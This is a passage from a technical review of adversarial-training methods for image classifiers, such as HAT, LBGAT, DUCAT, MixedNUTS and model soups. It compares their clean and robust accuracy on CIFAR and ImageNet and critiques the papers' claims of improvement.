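The gain in clean accuracy is more informative than the small effect on robustness, which may partly reflect the small number of boundary examples. Lamb and colleagues' adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 lost about seven points of accuracy under an attack of 1/255, so an attack of 0.8/255 would probably change the label of fewer than 7% of test images.

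The method that follows from this experiment, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), has two parts. It limits the perturbation of boundary examples to a tenth of the usual budget, and it adds an interpolation term called DICAR. For DICAR, the algorithm makes two versions of the same image, x₁ and x₂, by random cropping and flipping. It attacks each at full strength to get x₁′ and x₂′, then blends the attacked versions. The added loss is

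$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(f_\theta\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big),\;\lambda f_\theta(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f_\theta(x_2)\Big),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. If the network gives "frog" 90% for one clean version and 70% for the other, the target for an equal blend of the attacked versions is 80%. DICAR applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly.

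Wang and colleagues proved that, as the size of the attack approaches zero, DICAR penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output. In that limit, it therefore discourages curvature but not steepness, so a network whose output changes quickly but linearly would incur no penalty.

They compared RAAT with four other methods. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, and Cons-AT penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked versions of the same image. RAAT++ is a variant of RAAT that uses MART's loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, as percentages averaged over three runs.

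| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 59.95 / 27.27 |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 59.51 / 27.71 |
| MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 82.78 / 50.89 | 49.83 / 25.00 | 56.84 / 27.97 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 / 47.72 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 60.84 / 27.74 |
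| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 87.54 / 51.76 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 / 47.50 | 82.80 / 52.10 | 53.12 / 25.32 | 58.30 / 28.52 |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training, or leaves clean accuracy about the same. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gains 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 under AutoAttack, but its lead over Cons-AT is within the variation between runs. With the WRN-28-10, clean accuracy rises by only 0.05 points, so the clean-accuracy gap stays at about 8.5 points. The paper's headline improvements are harder to interpret because it reports the better of RAAT and RAAT++ separately for each measure, and no single network achieves both.

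On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, RAAT's gains over PGD training are somewhat larger, at 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 of robust accuracy. Plots in the paper show that DICAR and weaker attacks on boundary examples each help on their own, so interpolation accounts for only part of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method that averages weights. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. They present the result as better than 11 leading methods on the average of the two accuracies. Their comparison omits AR-AT, whose ResNet-18 has 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy, for a higher average. It also omits the ResNet-18 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which reached 85.71% and 52.48% in 2022, higher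 on both measures.

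## Does asking for less robustness on some examples help?

Asking for less robustness on some examples can raise clean accuracy without making a network less robust, but only with some methods. The best-supported method, Helper-based Adversarial Training, gains about one to three percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at equal or slightly better robustness. DUCAT reported larger gains, but an attack designed for it removed about half of its apparent robustness.

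For every image, ordinary adversarial training requires the network to resist all changes up to the same fixed size and to give the attacked image its original label with full confidence. Both requirements can be too strict for an image that resembles another class, especially if the attack changes what the image shows. Some methods therefore use smaller or weaker perturbations, while others train towards softer targets.

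### Weaker attacks and per-image budgets

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT). PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, which can carry an attacked frog deep into the region of deer images and an attacked deer into the region of frogs. The network then has to separate two groups that overlap. FAT avoids this by checking the network's prediction during the attack:

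1. PGD takes one step.
2. If the network still classifies the image correctly, PGD takes another.
3. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack stops, either at once or after a few extra steps set by the user.

Suppose an attack starts from the unaltered image, changes each pixel value by 2 levels per step, and stops after the second step because the network is fooled. No value has moved by more than 4 levels, although the budget allows 8. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, so training gradually becomes harder. Stopping early also saves computation.

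Other methods choose a separate budget for each image. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Balaji and colleagues argued that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which lowers clean accuracy, and too small for others, which limits robustness. Their method starts with a large budget for each image and adjusts it depending on whether PGD can fool the network within that budget.

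MMA, from Ding and colleagues, searches for the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image, then trains at that distance to push the decision boundary as far from the image as possible. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets perturbation budgets with fixed formulas instead of this search, and gives much larger budgets to images that are already robust.

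The table compares FAT and MMA with PGD training, using figures that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured or collected from other papers for *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024). It also includes Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT). All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Change from PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
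| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | – |
| FAT | 87.97% | 43.90% | +5.1 clean, −2.8 robust |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% | +2.6 clean, −9.5 robust |
| HAT | 84.90% | 49.08% | +2.0 clean, +2.3 robust |

FAT trades robustness for clean accuracy. The trade looks favourable, although the figures come from different papers with different training recipes. AR-AT's ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy as FAT's, 87.82%, and is 5.1 points more robust. For a WRN-34-10, RobustBench lists FAT at 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy, and TRADES at 84.92% and 53.08%. These differences are about one standard error, so they show no clear improvement.

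MMA loses far more robustness than it gains in clean accuracy. One possible reason is that it trains on only weak attacks for images near the boundary, which may leave them vulnerable at 8/255. Balaji and colleagues reported a better trade-off curve than that of standard adversarial training, but this was before AutoAttack existed, and RobustBench has no entry for their method.

### Helper examples

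Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed HAT to fix a different fault. They found that adversarial training can push the decision boundary much further from an image than the budget requires, at the expense of accuracy on nearby images of other classes. HAT limits this excess margin with extra training examples:

1. PGD attacks the image within the usual budget.
2. The algorithm extends the same perturbation beyond the budget, for example to twice its size, to make a helper example.
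3. A network with standard training classifies the attacked image, and its answer becomes the helper's label.
4. The robust network learns the original label for the attacked image and the new label for the helper.

If the attack raises a pixel value in a frog image from 120 to 128, the helper has the value 136. Suppose the standard network classifies the attacked image as a deer. The robust network is then trained to output "frog" at 128 and "deer" at 136, which encourages it to place the boundary between them. The helper may still look like a frog to a person, so HAT gives up some robustness to attacks larger than the budget by design.

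The table compares RobustBench results for HAT and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* with the same architectures. Both used a million synthetic images in training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and network | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | HAT | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 / 56.66 | 86.86 / 57.09 | 3.3 points |
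| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.16 / 60.97 | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.87 / 28.50 | 61.50 / 28.88 | 4.6 points |

HAT has higher clean accuracy in every row and is slightly more robust, so it did not gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. Differences in training recipe may explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, HAT's advantage is much smaller for the larger network, perhaps because a larger network can shape its decision boundary more precisely without HAT.

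### Should images near the boundary count more or less?

MMA uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary, and RAAT limits them to a tenth of the usual maximum size. GAIRAT instead gives these images a larger weight in the loss, because they are the easiest to attack and so need the most training. MAIL does the same but measures closeness to the boundary by the network's predicted probabilities.

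*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists results for all of these except RAAT. The networks in the table are WRN-34-10s trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images.

| Method | Images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | no special treatment | 87.66% | 52.65% |
| MMA | smaller perturbations | 87.80% | 43.10% |
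| GAIRAT | larger weight | 83.00% | 41.80% |
| MAIL | larger weight | 82.20% | 43.30% |

Neither approach beats treating all images alike. MMA matches the baseline's clean accuracy but is 9.6 points less robust, while GAIRAT and MAIL are worse on both measures. Weight averaging helps the baseline but does not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues used PGD without averaging to train a smaller WRN-28-10, which reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy.

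GAIRAT does better with extra real images. Its WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 89.36% clean and 59.64% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 89.69% and 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues' network. Extra data seems to remove the harm from reweighting, but GAIRAT still has no advantage.

The two sides are partly compatible, because an image's weight and the size of its perturbation can be set separately. A method could give an image near the boundary a small perturbation and a large weight. Still, the results suggest that distance from the boundary is a poor guide on its own. An image may be near the boundary because the network has not yet learned to recognise it, in which case more training could help, or because it really does resemble another class.

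### Targets from a standard network

Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) keeps the full perturbation budget but replaces the hard label. It trains two networks at once. The first trains normally on clean images and their labels. The second trains on attacked versions of those images to match the first network's logits for the clean originals. After training, the user keeps only the second network.

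For a photograph of a maple, the standard network might give maple 60% and oak 35%. The robust network learns to give those same probabilities under attack, and does not have to become certain that the tree is a maple. The probabilities also preserve some of what the standard network learned about which classes look alike.

On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an LBGAT WRN-34-10 with 88.22% clean and 52.86% robust accuracy. TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08% with the same architecture and budget, so LBGAT gains 3.3 points of clean accuracy at nearly equal robustness. The gain shrinks to about 0.6 points against a stronger baseline, since interpolating between the TRADES-AWP networks of Waseda and colleagues gives about 87.6% clean accuracy at LBGAT's robustness.

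Two LBGAT models on CIFAR-100 show how much a reported gain can depend on the chosen setting. RobustBench lists both as WRN-34-10s, but the weight of an added TRADES penalty is zero for one and six for the other.

| WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, penalty weight 0 | 70.25% | 27.16% |
| LBGAT, penalty weight 6 | 60.64% | 29.33% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.38% | 28.86% |

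The first LBGAT model has 9.6 points more clean accuracy than the second and 2.2 points less robust accuracy. Both use the same method, so this difference is a shift along LBGAT's own trade-off curve. At similar robustness, LBGAT adds 0.3 points of clean accuracy over the network in the last row. The gain would appear to be almost ten points if that network were compared with the first LBGAT model instead.

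LBGAT may still have an advantage at the less robust end of the curve. Its first model has higher clean and robust accuracy than Waseda and colleagues' WRN-34-10, which was trained with ordinary adversarial training and has 59.83% clean accuracy and 23.94% robust accuracy. Measuring any advantage over weight perturbation would require a network trained with weight perturbation and tuned to about 27% robust accuracy, but RobustBench lists none.

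### SCORE and the definition of robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* argues that the usual definition of robust error creates part of the conflict. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the classes for image x, f(x) the network's predicted probabilities, and D a distance between the two. The usual training objective and the proposed one, called SCORE, are

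$$\text{usual: }\max_{x'} D\big(p(x),f(x')\big),\qquad \text{SCORE: }\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'),f(x')\big).$$

Suppose an attack makes a frog image ambiguous, so that its true probabilities are now 60% frog and 40% deer. The usual objective still trains the network to give the original answer, while SCORE trains it to predict 60% and 40%. A network that always predicts the true probabilities has zero error under SCORE, with or without an attack, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

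The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities of an attacked image. If D obeys the triangle inequality, however,

$$D\big(p(x'),f(x')\big)\le D\big(p(x'),p(x)\big)+D\big(p(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can reduce only the second, which is the usual objective. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in TRADES does not obey the triangle inequality, so SCORE replaces it with a measure based on squared differences. SCORE changes training much less than the new definition suggests, because the network still learns to keep its answer for the clean image when the image is perturbed.

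The next table takes its baseline from the same paper as the HAT comparison, and every network was again trained with a million synthetic images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and network | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 89.01 / 63.35 |
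| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 63.66 / 31.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 65.56 / 33.05 |

SCORE raises clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.0 points in all four cases, but robust accuracy falls in three of them. On CIFAR-100, it gains about 1.3 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. Changing LBGAT's penalty weight gained more than four points for each point lost, so SCORE's CIFAR-100 results could easily be a shift along the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. AutoAttack uses the original hard labels, which may put a network trained for SCORE's definition of robustness at a disadvantage.

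### RPAT and smooth changes under attack

Wang and Liu question the assumption that networks fail on difficult images because they have not learned them well enough. They attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 and found that its logits moved less for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. A network with standard training showed the opposite pattern under random noise. They concluded that adversarial training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations of difficult images, so it learns little about where the decision boundary should be.

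A simpler possible explanation is that the network was already unsure about these images before the attack, so a small change in the logits was enough to flip its answers. The measurement would then reflect how close the images were to the decision boundary and would not show that the network had learned them too well.

Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) adds a term to the ordinary loss. The term penalises the network if its logits change by different amounts from the clean image to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the attacked image. If the "frog" logit is 6 for the clean image and 4 for the attacked one, the target at the midpoint is 5. A value of 5.8 would incur a penalty, because most of the change would then happen in the second half.

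Wang and Liu prove that the added term discourages curvature along the direction of the attack. However, a network whose logits do not change at all incurs no penalty, so the term does not directly prevent the excessive consistency that they blame for the trade-off.

They added RPAT to several existing training methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset, network and method | Without RPAT | With RPAT |
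|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 80.02 / 47.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 75.44 / 47.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD training | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.22 / 24.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, ReBAT | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, ReBAT with CutMix | 86.66 / 55.64 | 87.57 / 55.79 |

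The best evidence is in the two WRN-34-10 rows, where clean accuracy rises by 1.5 and 0.9 points and robustness stays about the same. The gain is less consistent with the ResNet-18, and MART loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Wang and Liu call their best results a new state of the art, but their comparison omits the 2022 WRN-34-10 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which has higher clean accuracy and robustness.

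### DUCAT's dummy classes

Wang and colleagues went further and stopped requiring the network to put a clean image and its attacked version in the same class. They had trained ResNet-18s with four methods and found that, for over 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. They took the shared failures as a sign that the training objective itself was too strict.

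Their method, DUCAT, gives each real class a partner called a dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. It works as follows:

1. A clean frog image gets a target of 75% "frog" and 25% "dummy frog".
2. An attacked frog image gets a target of 100% "dummy frog".
3. At test time, the system picks the largest of the 20 outputs. If it is a dummy class, the system replaces it with the matching real class.

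An attack that moves a frog image from "frog" to "dummy frog" therefore fails. With PGD training and a ResNet-18, DUCAT appeared to raise clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see all 20 outputs but does not know which dummy class belongs to which real one. They argued that this mapping is not part of the network, although they accepted that an attacker might infer it through repeated queries. The mapping should be easy to infer, since DUCAT trains the network to put attacked frog images in the frog dummy class. An attacker could run PGD on a few frog images and see which dummy class the network chooses.

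The DUCAT paper also reports tests with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen real or dummy class, but these attacks were weak. PGD training alone kept 73.02% accuracy when the target was a random real class, compared with 51.81% under the ordinary untargeted attack. DUCAT kept 70.23% when the target was a random real class, almost three points less than PGD training alone, though it was 13 points ahead under the untargeted attack.

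Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, then designed an attack that uses the mapping. If y is the true class, y + K its dummy class and z the logits, the attack succeeds only when

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i.$$

DAWA lowers both logits on the left together, concentrating on whichever is larger at each step. An ordinary attack may lower only the "frog" logit, which leaves "dummy frog" with the largest logit and the final answer still correct. The table gives results for ResNet-18s.

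| Dataset and base method | Base method: clean / AutoAttack | With DUCAT: clean / AutoAttack | With DUCAT: DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 88.81 / 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 80.65 / 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 83.42 / 47.72 | 89.51 / 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 56.56 / 25.02 | 70.71 / 25.20 | 10.55 |

In all four cases, adding DUCAT makes the network less robust than using the base method alone. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 17.2 points of robustness. Waseda and colleagues halved the training budget of TRADES-AWP and gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy while losing only 4.7 points of robustness, though with a larger network.

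## Can an accurate model and a robust model be combined after training?

Someone who already has an accurate network and a robust one can combine them without retraining either. On CIFAR-100, mixing the outputs of two such networks raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points over the robust network and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by two to three points. The mixture is still three to eight points less accurate on clean images than its accurate component, and both networks have to run on every image. Averaging the networks' weights leaves only one network to run, but there is less evidence about how robust that network is.

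### The margin condition

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the class probabilities of a network with standard training, g, and an adversarially trained one, h:

$$p_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x).$$

An attacker can make the accurate model predict almost any class, so a useful guarantee has to hold whatever g predicts. Suppose that, even under attack, h gives the correct class y a probability at least m higher than that of any other class. In the worst case, g gives some wrong class i a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0. Then

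$$p_y-p_i=\alpha(h_y-h_i)-(1-\alpha)\;\ge\;\alpha m-(1-\alpha),$$

so no wrong class can overtake the correct one if

$$m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The robust model h needs a margin of 0.67 when α = 0.6 and 0.33 when α = 0.75. Suppose that, for an attacked image of a frog, h assigns 60% to frog and 20% to deer, a margin of 0.4, while g assigns 100% to deer. With α = 0.6, the mixture assigns 36% to frog and 52% to deer, so the attack succeeds. With α = 0.75, it assigns 45% to frog and 40% to deer, so it still classifies the image correctly.

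Below α = 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, which is impossible. With two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD rose quickly around α = 0.5, from almost zero to over 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's accuracy. Mixing logits instead of probabilities would give no such guarantee, because logits have no upper limit and g's could outweigh h's at any α.

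The same threshold limits which clean mistakes the accurate model can correct. If h wrongly scores deer above frog by less than (1−α)/α, and g gives frog a probability of 1, the mixture predicts frog. Mixing therefore works best when the robust model has large margins on attacked images that it gets right and small margins on clean images that it gets wrong. The robust ResNet-18 had a median margin of 0.93 on the attacked images it got right and 0.38 on the clean images it got wrong. At α = 0.75, the accurate model can thus correct fewer than half of the robust model's clean mistakes. Lowering α to 0.6 lets it correct more of them but removes the guarantee for attacked images with margins between 0.33 and 0.67.

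### Adaptive smoothing

A fixed α gives the accurate model the same influence on clean and attacked images. Adaptive smoothing uses a third network, the mixing network, to set α for each image. Ideally, α is small for a clean image and close to 1 for an attacked one.

The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes internal features from both models as input. Bai and colleagues trained it on clean and attacked images while keeping the other two networks frozen. The training loss combines the mixture's classification loss with a penalty for favouring the wrong model.

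They also proved that a perfect choice of α exists if no input is within the perturbation budget of two images with different labels. The proof uses the correct label to pick whichever model is right. Like the nearest-image rule of Yang and colleagues, it shows that a solution exists but not how to find one for new images.

Attackers can also target the mixing network, since a perturbation that lowers α lets the non-robust model determine the prediction. On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained against PGD attacks that did not use its gradients kept 40.0% accuracy under those attacks, but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on AutoAttack's main gradient-based attacks raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.9%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 32.8%, when AutoAttack included a term that pushed α down. The robust model alone had 37.0%. The margin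 condition no longer guarantees any of this robustness unless the user sets a lower limit on α.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returned to a fixed α and changed the robust model's probabilities instead. It first reduces the accurate model's output to its top class, with probability 1. The mixture then gives the robust model's answer if the robust model's probability for that answer exceeds its probability for the accurate model's answer by more than (1−α)/α. Otherwise, the mixture gives the accurate model's answer.

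To separate the robust model's confident answers from its doubtful ones, MixedNUTS transforms its logits in four steps:

1. Rescale the image's logits to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add a constant c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a function that barely changes large positive values and brings negative ones close to zero.
3. Raise each value to a power p, keeping its sign.
4. Multiply by a constant s.

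For CIFAR-100, the constants are c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612. For an image whose two largest rescaled logits are 7 and 3, the transformation turns them into about 173 and 0.16, and the margin between their probabilities is almost 1. For an image where they are 3 and 2.6, they become about 0.16 and 0.01. The other 98 logits are close to zero, so all 100 classes get a probability of about 1%, and the margin is only 0.002. With α = 0.986, the threshold is 0.014, so the robust model determines the prediction for the first image and the accurate model for the second, even though α seems to leave the accurate model almost no influence.

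A search over 512 combinations of the three constants finds the one that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold. Of the attacked images that the robust model classifies correctly, 98.5% (99% on ImageNet) must also stay above the threshold, which determines α. The procedure needs no training, only one attack on 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 on a single GPU.

The transformation matters more than the mixing. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the plain mixture from *Mixing classifiers to alleviate the accuracy-robustness trade-off* had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy. With the same two networks, MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy.

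### Results against the robust component

As the robust component on CIFAR-100, both methods used the WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models*, and Bai, Anderson and colleagues also tested an older WRN-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits*. On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing again used the network from *Better Diffusion Models*, while MixedNUTS used the modified WRN-70-16 that led the leaderboard in 2023. On ImageNet, the robust component was a Swin-L. The accurate component was a ResNet-152 on both CIFAR datasets and a ConvNeXt V2-L on ImageNet. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. The CIFAR results are as listed on RobustBench.

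| Dataset and method | Accurate component, clean | Robust component | Mixture | Change from robust component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 98.50 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 | +1.98 / −2.63 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 98.50 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | +1.92 / −1.36 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing, older component | 91.38 | 69.15 / 36.88 | 80.18 / 35.15 | +11.03 / −1.73 |
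| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 91.38 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 85.21 / 38.72 | +9.99 / −3.94 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 91.38 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 83.08 / 41.80 | +7.86 / −0.86 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 86.18 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | +2.56 / −1.06 |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost, far more than moving along an ordinary trade-off curve would give. Changing LBGAT's penalty weight gained a little over four. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gains only 1.4 points per point lost. Waseda and colleagues got almost the same ratio by lowering the training perturbation budget of TRADES-AWP from 8/255 to 6/255, which raised clean accuracy by 1.91 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.43 points. However, their network started at 84.9% clean accuracy, where improvement is easier. MixedNUTS removed 29% of its robust component's clean errors,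 while the smaller budget removed 13%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust network alone is better than MixedNUTS only when attacks make up more than 90% of inputs on CIFAR-100, 71% on ImageNet or 59% on CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing is better than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 when attacks make up less than about 41% of inputs.

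A single score can hide this dependence. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), which trains a network with two teachers instead of mixing two finished models, ranks results by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this score is 55.6 for MixedNUTS, 54.4 for the robust component alone and 53.2 for adaptive smoothing. Adaptive smoothing comes last despite its ten-point gain in clean accuracy because the harmonic mean heavily penalises low robust accuracy.

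### The accurate component's extra data

Some of the gain comes from the ResNet-152's pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which the robust components did not have. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS recovered about half of the 16-point difference in clean accuracy between its two components. A standard WRN-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-100 has 80.75% accuracy, 5.5 points above the robust component. If mixing recovered half of that difference, the gain would be under three points instead of about eight.

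An early test of adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-10 combined a standard ResNet-18 with the TRADES WRN-34-10, both trained without extra images. The mixture reached 91.5% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell to 42.7%, from 53.1% for the TRADES model alone. AR-AT reaches 90.8% clean and 51.2% robust accuracy with a single WRN-34-10. The mixture is therefore much less robust than the best single-network training at similar clean accuracy, although a better robust component might have helped it.

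In one comparison, MixedNUTS combined two WRN-34-10s trained with TRADES code, one with the robustness penalty set to zero and the other with the usual weight of 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the combination had a better trade-off curve than single networks trained with intermediate weights. A single TRADES network as large as both components together did no better than the original WRN-34-10, so size alone did not produce the gain. However, Bai and colleagues trained the larger network with the smaller one's settings, which may not have suited it. The single networks were also a weak baseline, because TRADES-AWP with a reduced budget does better than plain TRADES.

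For someone choosing a product, the pretrained component is an advantage. Using the robust network requires no knowledge of the pretraining data, and a developer can swap in a better accurate model without searching for the constants again. But a stronger robust model may leave little to gain from combining the two. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so it alone beats the MixedNUTS system on both measures. Its clean accuracy is only 2.3 points below that of the ConvNeXt V2-L.

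### Computation and adaptive attacks

MixedNUTS takes 25% more computation per image than its robust component alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. Compared with the accurate ResNet-152 alone, it takes five times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 times as much on CIFAR-100. It has about 500 million parameters on both CIFAR datasets, nearly twice as many as the robust component.

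Testing a mixture's robustness also requires attacks designed for mixtures. When MixedNUTS reduces the accurate model's output to its top class, a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change that output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use the accurate model to guide its search. The flat part of GELU can also block the gradient from the robust model. Bai and colleagues therefore gave AutoAttack the gradients of a smooth substitute that mixes the models' ordinary probabilities.

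On CIFAR-100, a substitute that used the accurate model's smooth output but kept the logit transformation gave 42.97% robust accuracy, which would have made the mixture slightly more robust than its robust component. Square Attack then succeeded on 12 images where the gradient-based attacks had failed. When the substitute also bypassed most of the transformation, robust accuracy fell to 41.80%, and Square Attack succeeded on no further images.

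The margin condition limits how much a better attack on the accurate component could achieve, but it depends on the robust component's margins, which Bai and colleagues estimated with an attack before applying the transformation. On all three datasets, the final systems kept about 98% of their robust components' accuracy under attack, slightly below the search's target of 98.5% or 99%, so the target is not a proven minimum.

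*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives a clearer example of false robustness. It combines two classifiers that share one network's features. One is an ordinary output layer, which is accurate but fragile. The other assigns each image to the nearest class prototype and is more robust but less precise. An early version built its prototypes only from the ordinary layer's predictions. It seemed to resist attacks, but only because the step that selects the top class interfered with the attack, much as the same step in MixedNUTS would without a substitute. The final version adds a second type of prototype and trains the whole system jointly, so it no longer combines models that were already trained.

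### Averaging the weights

Averaging two networks' weights gives a single network that runs as fast as either one. This usually fails if the networks were trained independently, because they can represent the same feature in different units. If the first unit in one network responds to wheels and the second to ears, and the other network has them in the reverse order, averaging produces two units that each respond weakly to both. Averaging failed when Rebuffi and colleagues tried it with a standard and a robust network, but blending small adapters inside one shared network worked.

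Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point are different. If fine-tuning is short, each unit keeps roughly the same role, and the weights still correspond. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, used this to combine robust and standard models. A model soup is a weighted average of the parameters θ of several networks, which for two is

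$$\theta_w=w\,\theta_{\text{robust}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

The shared starting point has to be robust because, as Croce and colleagues note, short adversarial fine-tuning works poorly from a standard network, while a few epochs of fine-tuning on clean images can make a robust network accurate. They trained a ViT-B/16 adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned a copy on clean images for up to three epochs. Changing w then moved the soup smoothly between the robust accuracy of the first network and the clean accuracy of the second, with no training at the intermediate settings.

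A smooth curve does not show that soups improve the trade-off. Croce and colleagues did not plot other methods, such as adversarial training at smaller budgets, alongside this pair of networks, and they measured robustness with a 40-step attack instead of the full AutoAttack. Researchers also interpolate weights when fine-tuning CLIP, but usually to preserve accuracy on other datasets.

Croce and colleagues compared soups of networks, each trained against a different kind of attack, with a single network trained against all the attacks together. On CIFAR-10, they averaged WRN-28-10s trained for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. The best soup classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for the jointly trained network.

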